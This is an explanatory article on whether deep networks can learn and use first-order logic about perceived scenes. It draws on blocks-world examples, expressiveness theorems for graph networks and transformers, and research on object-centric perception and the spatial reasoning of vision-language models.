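# First-order logical reasoning in deep networks that perceive and act

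## What first-order reasoning about a perceived world requires

First-order logic is a formal language for statements about objects, their properties and the relations among them. A single statement can give a rule for every object, even when the number of objects is unknown. Early AI researchers built on it because, as Stuart Russell puts it in *Unifying Logic and Probability*, the real world "has things in it". Most AI today instead relies on deep networks, in which layers of simple numerical units turn an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output. Training adjusts the connections between the units until the outputs are right.

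Can a deep network learn the objects and relations that logical rules refer to from raw images? Can it draw conclusions from the rules, and act on those conclusions while the world changes? A toy scene is enough to distinguish these questions.

### Three blocks and one rule

Three blocks stand in a stack on a table, A on B and B on C. The objects are A, B and C, leaving out the table for now. A predicate is a property of an object or a relation among objects. This example uses two predicates: on(x, y), which holds when x rests directly on y, and clear(x), which holds when x has no block on it. A predicate applied to named objects, such as on(A, B), is a ground atom, and it is either true or false in a given scene. Three blocks give nine ground atoms with on, including impossible ones like on(A, A), and three with clear. Only on(A, B), on(B, C) and clear(A) are true in this scene.

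The letters x and y are variables, which stand for no block in particular. Quantifiers turn them into general statements: ∀ means "for all" and ∃ means "there exists". With ¬ for "not" and ↔ for "exactly when", the rule for clear blocks is

∀x (clear(x) ↔ ¬∃y on(y, x))

or, in words, any x is clear exactly when no y is on x. Replacing the variable x by a particular object is instantiation. Put B for x, and the rule makes B clear exactly when nothing is on B. A is on B, so B is not clear.

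In the textbook chapter *First-Order Logic*, Patrick Blackburn and Johan Bos formalize the idea of a scene as a model. A model consists of a domain, which is a non-empty set of objects, and an interpretation function, which assigns an object to each name and a set of objects, pairs or longer tuples to each predicate. For the stack, the function assigns the pairs (A, B) and (B, C) to "on" and the single object A to "clear". Blackburn and Bos point out that an object in the domain doesn't need a name. "For all x" still covers it, which is useful when the objects come from a camera and have no labels.

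First-order logic without quantifiers and variables is propositional logic, which treats "A is on B" as a single symbol with no structure in common with "B is on C". With three blocks, the rule for clear blocks becomes three rules, one for each block. For example, A is clear exactly when B is not on A and C is not on A. Adding a fourth block, D, requires a fourth rule and one more condition in each of the other three. A hundred blocks require a hundred rules with ninety-nine conditions each, while the first-order rule stays the same for any number of blocks.

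The savings grow quickly in richer domains. Russell estimates that the rules of chess fill one page in first-order logic, 100,000 pages in propositional logic, and 10^38 pages in the language of finite automata, which treats each complete state of the game as a unit. He also argues that a concise set of rules is more learnable. Learning one rule from examples is far easier than learning a hundred separately, most of them for blocks the learner has rarely encountered.

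For a fixed, finite set of objects, one can translate first-order rules into propositional ones without losing any conclusions. *Neural-Symbolic Computing* (2019), a survey of methods that join networks with logic, describes this "propositionalisation" as efficient and a good fit for neural networks. This translation becomes a problem when the set of objects is open or the language has function symbols. If next(t) names the moment after t, then next(next(t)) names another, and the list of things to translate never ends. *Dimensions of Neural-symbolic Integration* (2005) attributes the early lead of propositional systems to this problem, since networks and propositional theories are both finite. First-order reasoning also raises the problem of variable binding, which means keeping track of which object each variable currently stands for.

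### Checking, deriving and learning

People often use "logical reasoning" for three different tasks.

In the easiest case, the scene is completely known and the task is to check whether a formula is true in it. A short program can check the rule for clear blocks by going through the blocks one by one and looking for anything on top of each. Blackburn and Bos call this task querying and consider it the simplest of the inference tasks they discuss.

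Deriving consequences is harder, because the known facts usually don't describe the scene completely. A set of statements entails a further statement if the further statement is true in every possible world in which the whole set is true. Suppose A is green, C is not green, and the colour of B is unknown. Some green block must then rest directly on a block that is not green. If B is green, that block is B, which rests on C; if B is not green, it is A, which rests on B. The conclusion is certain even though no one can say which block it is. A program that only checks formulas in a fully specified scene would need the colour of B before it could start.

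Derivation can also yield less than checking. The facts on(A, B) and on(B, C), together with the rule for clear blocks, do not entail clear(A), because they do not rule out a fourth block on top of A. The conclusion follows only with the added premise that the list of blocks, and of what rests on what, is complete. Russell distinguishes closed-universe languages, which assume that every object has a name on the list, from open-universe languages such as full first-order logic, which do not. A camera provides pixels without such a list. If the top of A lies outside the picture, clear(A) may be a good guess, but it cannot yet be derived.

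A third task is to learn the rule from examples. The learner receives scenes with their true and false ground atoms and has to find the formula. One stack is not enough to determine it, because the wrong rule "a block is clear exactly when it rests on a block that rests on another block" also fits the stack of A, B and C, though it fails on a stack of two. In *Neuro-Symbolic Robotics*, a survey of robots that combine networks with symbols, Ugur, Ahmetoglu and colleagues distinguish three kinds of learning system. Some learn to recognise predicates that a programmer chose, some start with working predicates and learn the conditions and effects of actions, and some discover the predicates themselves.

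A network that correctly answers "is B clear?" for a thousand photographs of stacked blocks has shown that it can perceive a scene and check whether a statement is true of it. This leaves open whether the network can derive anything about a block outside the frame, or whether it could have found the rule for when a block is clear.

### A camera and a gripper

So far the blocks have come with labels. Now a camera faces the table, and a robot arm with a gripper lifts the blocks.

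Inside a computer, on(A, B) is a string of characters. If "on" is renamed "r7" and "A" is renamed "k2" throughout, every derivation still goes through, because the program works only on the shapes of the symbols. Something else must make the string a statement about two particular pieces of wood. *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) compares this difficulty to learning Chinese from a Chinese/Chinese dictionary, where each entry leads only to more Chinese characters and never to the things they refer to. Symbol grounding means tying a name or predicate to what the system perceives.

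To connect on(x, y) to the world, the system needs a detector for the features that all cases of "on" share and that confusable cases lack. Storing the camera image is not enough because, as Harnad argued, an image means nothing by itself, and images of different situations shade into one another. Block A may sit squarely on B, or slightly askew, or in bad light, or it may stand just behind B and look as if it were on top. Harnad proposed that neural networks learn such detectors and that further symbols be defined by combining the symbols they ground. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes, and who learns that a zebra is a horse with stripes, could pick out a zebra at first sight. Similarly, once on(x, y) has a reliable detector, the rule for clear blocks connects clear(x) to the world, provided the system has found all the blocks.

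To grasp an object, a robot needs more than correct truth values. The predicate on(A, B) is true whether A sits in the middle of B or hangs halfway over the edge, but the gripper's fingers must close in a different place in each case. Ugur and colleagues observe that a plan can be correct and still fail because its symbols are too coarse for the situation.

A robot must also reason about how the world changes over time. Suppose it has to lift block B, and the gripper may lift a block only if the block is clear. A is on B, so the arm must first move A to the table. *The Blocks World*, a set of teaching notes, writes such a step as Move(b, x, y), with conditions that must hold beforehand (b is on x, and both b and y are clear) and effects that hold afterwards (b is on y, and x is clear). Planning languages use the same pattern. A robot could work out both steps from one photograph and carry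 them out without looking again. But if A slips from the gripper and drops back onto B, the expected effect clear(B) is false, and the arm reaches for a covered block.

In a closed loop, each new observation can change the next action. The camera takes another picture, the system again finds on(A, B) true, the rule again implies that B is not clear, and the arm goes back for A. Many machines run closed loops without logic, such as a gripper that tightens when a block begins to slide. A loop uses first-order reasoning only if the new picture changes the truth value of a ground atom, that atom changes a conclusion, and the conclusion changes the action.

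### The challenge of 1988

Doubts about whether neural networks could do any of this are older than deep learning. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn observed that anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, a property they called systematicity. They argued that people have this property because the two thoughts consist of the same parts in a different arrangement, and that the neural networks of the day, called "connectionist" models, had no such parts and arrangements, only units that excite or inhibit one another.

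One of their arguments applies directly to a scene of blocks. If block A stands on B and C stands on D, a system might store the scene as the features A-upper, B-lower, C-upper and D-lower. But the same features also describe A on D and C on B. A feature for each complete fact, such as A-upper-on-B, removes the ambiguity, but the number of features grows rapidly, and the system is back to propositional symbols without parts. Inference has the same problem. The step from "Rover bites" to "something bites" is valid because of its form, whoever Rover is, whereas a network that learns by association acquires the steps that were frequent in its training.

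John McCarthy, a founder of AI and its leading advocate of logic, made a narrower complaint in *Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism* (1987), a reply to Smolensky's *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988). He wrote that the examples he had seen suffered from the "unary or even propositional fixation of 1950s pattern recognition". Their predicates described one fixed object at a time. A network could classify a room by whether it contained a stove, but a butler's pantry is defined by its position between the kitchen and the dining room, and McCarthy thought recognising one might require an entirely different network. He wanted representations that tolerate elaboration. For example, an English speaker who is told that Q stands for the sound "ch" in transcribed Chinese names can use the fact at once, without retraining.

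Neither complaint proves that networks cannot reason. McCarthy was describing examples, and he thought it very likely that a process below the level of symbols could provide the descriptions a robot needs. Fodor and Pylyshyn granted that a network can implement a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer. They objected that such a network would only be running a symbolic system and would explain nothing about thought. Several researchers offered models in reply, but *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) judged it generally unclear whether these met the challenge. The tests implied by the two complaints are now more useful than the dispute itself. A researcher can exchange A and B, add a relation, or state a new exception, and see what the system does.

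### Four requirements, read in two ways

For the robot at the table, the whole ability comes to four requirements.

1. The system learns entities and predicates from raw images. Nobody gives it the blocks' coordinates or tells it which pairs stand in the relation on.
2. It performs inference with variables, so that a rule applies to a block that no training scene contained.
3. It acts in a closed loop from its conclusions, and revises them when A falls back onto B.
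4. It learns all three jointly. A failed lift can then correct the detector for on, as well as the movement of the arm.

The question can be read strictly, so that one trained system must meet all four requirements, or functionally, so that any combination of parts counts if it behaves as they require. On the functional reading, a detector trained on photographs, a hand-written inference program and a separate motor controller could together qualify, and joint learning matters only for what it adds to the behaviour.

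Harnad supplies arguments for both. He called it "hopelessly modular" to expect symbols from above and perception from below to meet somewhere in the middle, and a detector connected to an inference program is that kind of arrangement. But he conceded in a footnote that grounding is strictly a problem for models of the mind. If ungrounded symbols produce all the performance an engineer wants, the engineer has no reason to require grounding. He still suspected that grounding would improve performance, especially in robotics and machine vision, and experiments with robots can test that.

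The functional reading needs demanding tests, because good behaviour over a narrow range is easy to achieve. Harnad took from Wittgenstein the distinction between following a rule and merely behaving in accordance with it. A thermostat turns the furnace on below 70 degrees, but the rule appears nowhere inside it. A robot that never reaches for a covered block, because no one in its training videos ever did, may also be merely behaving in accordance with a rule. If so, it fails the strict reading, which requires inference with variables. Whether it satisfies the functional reading depends on how wide a range of situations it handles correctly, such as twenty blocks, a block half hidden under a towel, or an exception that someone has just announced.

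## Which first-order statements a neural network can compute

Suppose perception has already succeeded, and a network receives the blocks as a list of objects with their colours and relations. For each block, it must decide whether a given first-order formula is true of it. Mathematicians now know fairly precisely which formulas the common kinds of network can compute. Their theorems concern expressiveness, which is what a network can compute with the best possible weights, and do not establish whether training finds those weights.

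### Message passing between blocks

A graph neural network works on a graph, whose nodes stand for objects and whose edges join objects that stand in some relation. Let each block be a node, with an edge between any two blocks that touch. Every node carries a vector, a list of numbers that at first records only the block's colour. In each layer, every node adds up the vectors of its neighbours and computes its own new vector from this sum and its old vector. In the simplest version, the update for a node v is

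new x(v) = σ( x(v)·C + Σ x(u)·A + b )

where the sum runs over the neighbours u of v. C and A are matrices of weights, b is a vector of constants, and σ raises every number below 0 to 0 and lowers every number above 1 to 1. After the last layer, the network reads "true" or "false" off each node's vector. All nodes use the same C, A and b, so one set of weights serves for three blocks or a hundred, just as one first-order rule does.

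The rule for clear blocks needs only one layer. The graph has an arrow from each block to the block it rests on, and every block starts with the number 1. For each block, the layer adds up the numbers arriving along its incoming arrows, which gives m for a block with m blocks directly on it. The layer then outputs σ(1 − m), which is 1 if m is 0 and 0 otherwise. In the stack of A on B on C, only A gets a 1.

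Nested formulas take more layers. Barceló, Kostylev and colleagues (2020), in *The Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks*, gave a recipe that reserves one entry of the vector for each part of a formula. Take the property "x is red and touches at least two blocks that are not blue":

Red(x) ∧ ∃≥2y (E(x, y) ∧ ¬Blue(y))

E(x, y) means that x and y touch, and ∃≥2 is a counting quantifier, "there are at least two". The formula has five parts, and each entry follows its own rule:

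1. "Red" keeps its old value.
2. "Blue" keeps its old value.
3. "Not blue" is σ(1 − Blue).
4. "Touches at least two blocks that are not blue" is σ(m − 1), where m is the sum of entry 3 over the neighbours.
5. The whole formula is σ(entry 1 + entry 4 − 1), which is 1 only if both entries are 1.

Suppose a red block touches a green, a yellow and a blue one. Its vector then develops like this:

| After layer | Red | Blue | Not blue | At least two | Whole formula |
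|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (input) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The fourth entry is still 0 after the first layer because the neighbours' "not blue" entries were 0 in the input. In the second layer, the green and yellow blocks each contribute a 1, so the entry becomes σ(2 − 1) = 1.

Barceló and colleagues proved that the recipe works for every formula of graded modal logic, whose formulas combine colours using "not", "and" and quantifiers of the form "at least N neighbours of x satisfy …". Conversely, they proved that if a first-order property of a node lies outside graded modal logic, no plain message-passing network computes it on all graphs, whatever functions its designer picks for adding and combining. This converse holds only for first-order properties. Soeteman, Benedikt and colleagues (2026) point out in *How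 Expressive Are Graph Neural Networks in the Presence of Node Identifiers?* that plain networks can also check whether a node has more neighbours of one kind than of another, which no first-order formula can state.

The main limit is distance, because messages travel only one edge per layer. Suppose a network with L layers is given a chain of L + 2 red blocks, and the property to compute is "x is red, and there is a green block somewhere". If the last block is painted green, the property becomes true of the first block, but the first block's vector stays the same because the green block is L + 1 edges away. Adding layers does not help if the green block is in a separate stack, because no chain of edges leads to it.

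### A view of the whole scene

A global readout fixes this. In each layer, the network also sums the vectors of all nodes in the graph and passes the total to every node. Barceló and colleagues proved that networks with a readout can compute every property in C2, the fragment of first-order logic that allows counting quantifiers but only two variables.

Two variables go further than one might expect, because a formula can reuse them. "x is red, and some block that does not touch x touches at least two blue blocks" mentions four blocks, but it fits into C2:

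Red(x) ∧ ∃y (¬E(x, y) ∧ ∃≥2x (E(y, x) ∧ Blue(x)))

A network with a readout first marks every block that touches at least two blue ones. It then counts the marked blocks in the whole scene and, for each block, the marked blocks among its neighbours. A red block satisfies the formula if it has fewer marked neighbours than there are marked blocks in the scene.

Hauke and Wałęga (2025) proved in *Aggregate-Combine-Readout GNNs Are More Expressive Than Logic C2* that C2 is not the exact limit, settling a question that had been open for five years. Their example is the property of being a strict linear order, which the relation "above" has in a single tower of blocks. The usual definition includes transitivity (if x is above y and y is above z, then x is above z), which takes three variables. They proved that no C2 formula can express this property, but a network can check it by counting. In a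 tower of four blocks, the numbers of blocks above each block are 0, 1, 2 and 3. The network turns these counts into 1, 10, 100 and 1000, and then each block adds up the new values of the blocks above it. The bottom block gets 1 + 10 + 100 = 111. The relation is a strict linear order if all blocks have different counts and the sum for every block with n blocks above it is written as n ones.

The result does not depend on powers of ten. Funk and Kojelis (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Expressive Power of GNNs with Global Readout*, showed this with a six-layer network that uses only ordinary sums. The network counts edges and two-step paths. Three blocks in a tower have three "above" edges and exactly one two-step path, from the top block through the middle one to the bottom. If the relation ran in a circle instead, there would be three such paths.

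The exact logic of networks with a readout is still unknown in general, but it is known under two restrictions. Funk and Kojelis showed that if each node has at most a fixed number of neighbours, the first-order properties these networks can compute are those of graded modal logic plus quantifiers of the form "at least N nodes in the whole graph". Blocks of equal size on a table meet this condition, since only a limited number fit around one block. Cuenca Grau, Feng and Wałęga (2025), in *The Correspondence Between Bounded Graph Neural Networks and Fragments of First-Order Logic*, instead restricted the network so that it stops counting identical messages above some fixed number. Such networks compute exactly the properties in C2 if they add up messages from neighbours and non-neighbours separately.

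### Two triangles and a hexagon

Take six blocks of the same colour and arrange them in a ring, so that each touches two others. Then rearrange them into two separate rings of three. A three-variable formula tells the two scenes apart:

∃x ∃y ∃z (E(x, y) ∧ E(y, z) ∧ E(z, x))

It says that three blocks touch one another, which is true of the two triangles and false of the hexagon.

A message-passing network cannot tell the two scenes apart. At the start, all blocks in both scenes have the same vector. Each block then receives two copies of that vector, and since all blocks apply the same weights, they all compute the same new vector. The same happens at every later layer. A readout cannot separate the scenes either, because it sums six copies of the same vector in both. Grohe (2021), in *The Logic of Graph Neural Networks*, uses this pair to illustrate a general correspondence. The Weisfeiler–Leman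 test compares graphs by repeatedly recolouring each node according to its own colour and its neighbours' colours. If the test cannot separate two graphs, no message-passing network or C2 formula can.

This is compatible with the result of Hauke and Wałęga because the two results concern different questions. For any particular tower and any relation that isn't a tower, some C2 formula separates the two. But a single network can separate towers of every height from relations that aren't towers, which no single C2 formula can do.

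One way to recognise the triangles is to mark a block. Soeteman and ten Cate (2025), in *Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks with Hierarchical Node Individualization*, run an inner network once for every node, each time with that node marked. The network can then check whether three steps along the edges can lead back to the marked block. This is possible in a triangle but not in a hexagon, where returning always takes an even number of steps. Marking corresponds to a logical operator that names the current node for the rest of the formula. It also requires more computation. With n nodes and l layers, an ordinary network sends at most l·n² messages, and each level of nested marking multiplies this bound by about n.

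Higher-order networks keep a vector for every pair or triple of objects. A network on triples can separate whatever three-variable counting logic can separate, and so on for longer tuples. But the number of tuples grows quickly, and a hundred blocks give a million triples. Neural Logic Machines, which learn rules over such tuples, have the same problem. *The Logical Expressiveness of Topological Neural Networks* (Akbari, Souza and Garg, 2026) extended the correspondence to networks whose units include edges and faces as well as nodes. For n units in tuples of length k, the matching test for these networks takes time of order n^(2k+2), or n^6 for pairs. No fixed tuple length suffices for all graphs. Grohe recounts a 1992 theorem by Cai, Fürer and Immerman, which shows that for every length from three up, there are two different graphs that the corresponding test cannot separate.

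Giving each node a unique identifier seems to be a simpler solution. A camera almost provides such identifiers, since no two blocks occupy the same place and their coordinates therefore tell them apart. Soeteman and colleagues studied what a network gains from unique identifiers if its answer must not depend on which node got which identifier. For instance, a node can check whether it has at least two neighbours by subtracting the smallest identifier it receives from the largest and testing whether the difference is above zero. If a network that sums its messages can use arbitrary functions, identifiers allow it to compute every property that depends only on a node's surroundings up to some fixed distance, including whether the node lies on a triangle.

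Ordinary trained networks use continuous functions. Soeteman and colleagues proved that if such a network must output a positive number for "yes" and a negative one for "no", identifiers add nothing to what a network with sums and continuous functions could compute without them. Identifiers do help if "no" may be exactly zero, but small changes in trained weights can disturb an exact zero. Coordinates are more informative than arbitrary identifiers because they give the distance between two blocks. The theorem therefore gives a lower bound on what a robot's network could compute from positions.

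### Transformers and the number of bits

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, read a sequence of tokens, such as a written list of the facts about a scene. In each layer, every position computes a weighted average over the positions available to it. The logic that describes a transformer depends on how many bits it uses for each number.

A fixed-precision network stores each number in the same number of bits however long the input is. Ahvonen, Funk and colleagues (2026) report in *Expressive Power of Graph Transformers via Logic* that fixed-precision transformers that only look backwards have the same expressive power as a temporal logic with operators for the past. They credit this result to Li and Cotterell (2025), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models*, among others. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*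 (2026) gives a translation into first-order logic with two variables and an order on positions. Every number in the network has only finitely many possible values, so for each value one can write a formula that is true at exactly the positions where the number takes that value. The translation starts at the input, where the formula lists the symbols that produce the value, and proceeds layer by layer. Because the precision is fixed, the formulas only have to count repeated values up to some limit.

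Theorists often assume logarithmic precision instead, where the number of bits grows slowly with the length of the input. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed in 2023 that first-order logic with majority quantifiers, which say "for more than half of the positions", can express everything such a transformer computes. This is only an upper bound, so a transformer may not be able to compute everything in that logic. Adding a predicate that reads the binary digits of a position makes the logic describe exactly TC0, the problems that circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve with gates that count their inputs. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that Chiang and colleagues placed both fixed-precision and log-precision transformers inside TC0.

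Whether a network uses exact real numbers or floating-point numbers can change which statements it can express. Ahvonen and colleagues studied networks that combine message passing with attention over all nodes. With exact real numbers, these networks can tell whether a graph has more red nodes than blue ones, but not whether it has at least ten red nodes, because attention computes averages, which stay the same when every node is duplicated. With the floating-point numbers of real computers, very small numbers are rounded to zero, so the networks can count up to a fixed number but can no longer compare proportions in graphs of arbitrary size.

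Fixed depth causes a different problem. A block x is above y if x is on y, or on something that is above y. Any given first-order formula can follow such a chain only for a limited distance. Grohe shows that each additional level of nested quantifiers can double this distance by introducing a midpoint, so ten levels cover 1,024 steps. But no first-order formula that uses only the relation "on" defines "above" for towers of every height. A transformer with a fixed number of layers likewise performs a fixed number of steps in sequence.

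Writing intermediate steps relaxes this limit, because the model can read its own output and continue from there. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) cites a result by Li and colleagues that such steps allow a transformer of constant depth to solve inherently serial problems that would otherwise need proportionally more layers. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024) that, under certain assumptions about the architecture, transformers that write a polynomial number of steps can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. These are also the problems that can be expressed by adding recursive definitions, like the one for "above", to first-order logic, provided that the objects are ordered.

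### What no procedure can decide

These theorems are about checking formulas in a known scene, not deriving consequences in full first-order logic. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved independently in 1936 that no procedure can take any set of first-order statements and any conclusion and always halt with a correct answer to whether the conclusion follows. A systematic search will find a proof if the conclusion follows, but may run forever if it doesn't.

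Neither neural networks nor symbolic programs can decide first-order entailment, so this limit is not an objection to neural networks in particular. A network with a fixed number of layers always halts, so it must be wrong about some entailments, and a theorem prover that stops after an hour must sometimes stop without an answer.

Finite scenes and restricted fragments are a fairer test of neural networks. If A, B and C are known to be the only objects, their twelve ground atoms allow at most 2^12 = 4,096 possible worlds. A program can check whether the conclusion is true in every world where the premises are true. With ten blocks, there are 110 atoms and about 10^33 worlds. The problem is still decidable, but it needs a more efficient method than checking every world. Some fragments are decidable even without a limit on the number of objects, such as C2, for which logicians found a decision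 procedure in the 1990s.

Reasoning in a logic can be harder than checking its formulas. Soeteman and colleagues describe a logic that can express, for example, that exactly one red node is reachable in two steps. A network with node identifiers can check any formula of this logic in a given graph, but no algorithm can decide, for every formula, whether some graph makes it true.

### Computing a formula and learning it

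In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that robust AI needs hybrid systems, which combine deep learning with symbol manipulation, especially operations over variables. The theorems show that neural networks can compute some general statements over variables, which would contradict his argument if he meant that they cannot compute any. For example, one fixed set of weights can recognise a red block with two neighbours that are not blue, and it works for every block in every finite scene.

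But Marcus was mainly concerned with what networks learn. One of his examples is a simple network trained only on even numbers to copy binary numbers. Given an odd number, it gets the last digit wrong, because that digit was always 0 in training and the network has separate weights for each digit. A message-passing network with one node per digit would use the same weights for every digit, so a copying rule learned on the other digits would carry over to the last. This supports Marcus's case as much as it weakens it, because the network generalises thanks to something its designer built in that behaves like a variable.

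Training may fail to find a formula even when the network can express it. Barceló and colleagues trained networks on 5,000 random graphs and tested them on graphs of similar and larger sizes. On the formula "x is red, and there is a blue node somewhere", a single layer with a readout scored 100% on all the test graphs. Plain networks with seven layers scored about 89% on line-shaped graphs, where always answering "false" would have scored about 80%.

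They then tested C2 formulas that nest quantifiers about non-neighbours, such as "between N and M nodes that are not neighbours of x are blue". With one level of nesting, networks with a readout still scored 100%. With three levels, the three-layer version scored 82% on its training graphs and 75% on larger ones. About half of the nodes had the property, so guessing would have scored about 50%. The failure to fit the training data suggests that training did not find suitable weights, or that three layers were too few for a formula this deep. On a standard benchmark of protein interactions, the readout brought no improvement.

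*On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang et al., 2022) describes a subtler failure in BERT, a small language model from 2018. Zhang and colleagues proved that some setting of BERT's weights solves every problem in a class of propositional deduction problems, then trained BERT on examples from that class. BERT was almost perfect on new problems sampled the same way, but its accuracy fell when they sampled problems from the same class in another way. It had learned to use statistical clues, such as the number of rules in a problem, which correlates with the answer. Language models have improved enormously since then, so the result is weak evidence of how well they reason today. The method is still useful, because researchers can distinguish a learned rule from a learned correlation by changing how they sample the same problems.

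Some later experiments were more encouraging. Soeteman and ten Cate trained their networks with marked nodes and found that up to two levels of marking improved predictions on a benchmark of molecules. The networks also separated highly regular graphs that networks operating on triples of nodes cannot tell apart. For transformers, recent theory, including *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers: A Few Long Strings can Beat Many Short Ones*, has turned to which examples are worth training on. Longer examples can help because two formulas may agree on every short input and differ only on longer ones, just as a wrong rule for clear blocks fitted a stack of three.

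## Turning images into objects and relations

The theorems about expressiveness took the list of objects as given. A robot starts from an image and has to build the list itself, although some experiments with video games skip this by reading the objects from the game's memory. For the stack of A on B on C, the work has four steps:

1. Find the entities, here three blocks.
2. Give each entity a vector that describes it.
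3. Match the entities to those in the previous image, so that A is still A after it moves.
4. Score every property for every entity, and every relation for every ordered pair.

A function that gives a ground atom a truth value between 0 and 1 is a valuation function. For properties it can be a small network that reads one object's vector, and for relations one that reads two. A good result for the stack might look like this:

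| x | on(x, A) | on(x, B) | on(x, C) | clear(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.94 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.91 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

The rows depend on the first three steps. If the system misses block A, the first row and column disappear, and B looks clear.

### Slots

It is possible to find entities without any labels. Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, described a module that sits on top of an ordinary image network. The image network turns the picture into a grid of feature vectors, one for each small patch. The module adds K further vectors, called slots, which start out random and should each end up describing one object. It first scores every patch i against every slot j:

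M(i, j) = k(patch i) · q(slot j) / √D

Here k and q are learned linear maps into a common space with D dimensions. The scores then become shares:

attn(i, j) = exp M(i, j) / Σₗ exp M(i, l)

The sum runs over the slots, so the shares of each patch add up to 1, and one slot can gain a patch only if others lose it. Finally, each slot receives the weighted mean of the patches it has won:

update(j) = Σᵢ attn(i, j) · v(patch i) / Σᵢ attn(i, j)

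where v is another learned map. A small recurrent network merges this update with the old slot, and the cycle repeats, three times in the original experiments.

Consider an example with two slots and two patches, one from block A and one from block B. If patch A happens to score 2 with slot 1 and 0 with slot 2, its shares are 0.88 and 0.12. If patch B has these scores reversed, slot 1's update is 88% patch A and 12% patch B. Slot 1 now resembles block A more than before, and the next round usually widens the difference.

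A decoder draws each slot as a separate picture with a mask, then overlays the pictures to reconstruct the image. The only training signal is the difference between this reconstruction and the original. On rendered scenes with up to six simple solids, the masks scored 98.8%, excluding the background, on an index where 0 means a random grouping of pixels and 100% a perfect one. Locatello and colleagues also trained a version on labelled properties, which produces one-place predicates directly: one small classifier, applied to every slot, predicts shape, colour, material, size and position. Because slots come in no fixed order, an algorithm pairs them with the labels.

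The user chooses the number of slots. Spare slots mostly stay empty, as when a model has seven slots for four objects, but if there are fewer slots than objects, either a slot covers two objects or an object is missed. The user can raise the number after training, and the model still segmented scenes of up to ten objects well with eleven slots, but the user has to know that more are needed. *MetaSlot* (2025) is one attempt to remove the fixed number.

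Reconstruction also doesn't define what an object is. In one of five training runs on a dataset of Tetris-like shapes, the model cut the image into stripes. A mug and its handle may end up in one slot or two, whichever helps the decoder. But a robot may need the whole mug for one rule and the handle for another. Locatello and colleagues also expected complicated backgrounds and textures to cause trouble.

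### Detectors, and the same block a second later

Trained detectors learn what counts as an object from examples. People draw labelled boxes around the objects in many photographs, and the network learns to output boxes, labels and confidence scores. A segmenter learns to output exact outlines instead. The list of boxes can have any length, so changing object counts are less of a problem than for slots. However, the annotators' choices fix whether a handle counts as a separate object, and a classical detector outputs no boxes for categories they never labelled.

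General-purpose models can now detect and segment objects too. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath et al., 2026) compared six of them with specialised systems and with people. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra outscored the specialised systems on object detection (89.1 to 78.4) and segmentation (81.3 to 77.0). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored only 31.1 on detection, so general ability does not guarantee this skill.

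Video is harder. GPT-6 Astra scored 84.5 on video segmentation, where the specialised model scored 91.0 and the other five general models scored below 60. Slots start out random, so the slot that holds A in one frame may hold B in the next. *Selective Synergistic Learning for Video Object-Centric Learning* (2026) lists the cues that researchers have added to prevent this. SAVi and its successor SAVi++ use motion and depth, and SlotContrast trains on comparisons between the slots of consecutive frames. These cues do not always suffice. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (2026) reports that in VideoSAUR, another of these models, object identities "bleed across slot boundaries".

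Occlusion makes it important to match objects across frames. If the arm passes in front of B for a second, B has no pixels in the image, and a system that works frame by frame drops B's row from the table. A rule about "all blocks" then silently skips B. When a block comes back into view, the system must decide whether it is B or a new one. If the block looks just like B, the system has little besides position and time to help it decide.

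### Asking a model about the scene

A vision-language model takes images and text as input. One can show it the stack, ask "Is A on B?", and use the answer as a truth value. This needs no new labels and no fixed vocabulary of predicates, because the model has already learned from huge numbers of images paired with text.

Some models in the CLIP family cannot tell left from right. CLIP consists of an image network and a text network, trained so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors. *Discarded or Unreachable?* (2026) describes 24 such models trained from scratch, some on captions that always stated a true relation. They averaged 50.0% on choosing between "left" and "right", which is chance. The text vectors for the two words stayed almost identical, because the words occur in nearly the same contexts and the training did not require the models to separate them. Other researchers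 have taught the distinction to small models on synthetic data, so the failure is specific to this kind of training at these scales.

Models that write out answers do much better, but their answers can depend on how the question is worded. In *Seeing is not Enough* (2026), adding a verification procedure to the prompt raised a Gemini model's score from 44% to 87% on 100 captions about spatial relations. Similar advice slightly lowered a Mistral model's score. Each caption was either true or false, so 44% is worse than guessing, and some of the gain may come from how the model answered rather than from what it could see.

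A second weakness is judging depth. *CueClash* (Dan, 2026) uses rendered scenes in which the flat image suggests the wrong answer exactly half the time. In one scene, a cube spans 132 pixels and the gap between two other objects spans only 60, but the cube would fit through because it is nearer the camera and so looks larger. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash all answered that it would not fit. Across five relations, including "touching" and "between", the three models were right 76 to 86% of the time at low reasoning effort. On scenes of medium difficulty, GPT-5.5 was right 96% of the time when the flat image suggested the right answer and 61% when it suggested the wrong one. More reasoning reduced this difference on "fits" for Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 but did not eliminate it.

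These scenes are deliberately difficult. When Dan placed objects at random, the flat cues for four of the relations were right 82 to 99% of the time, so a model that relies on them will usually do well on ordinary photographs. Exceptions are more common in a robot arm's work than in photography, for example when one block stands just behind another and seems to rest on it.

### Features on the wrong object

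Suppose a network has learned features for red, blue, square and circle. A picture of a red square and a blue circle activates all four, and so does a picture of a blue square and a red circle. Something must record which colour belongs to which shape. This is the binding problem, a visual relative of Fodor and Pylyshyn's complaint about networks that store A-upper and B-lower as separate features. (Keeping track of variables in written text is a related problem with its own literature.)

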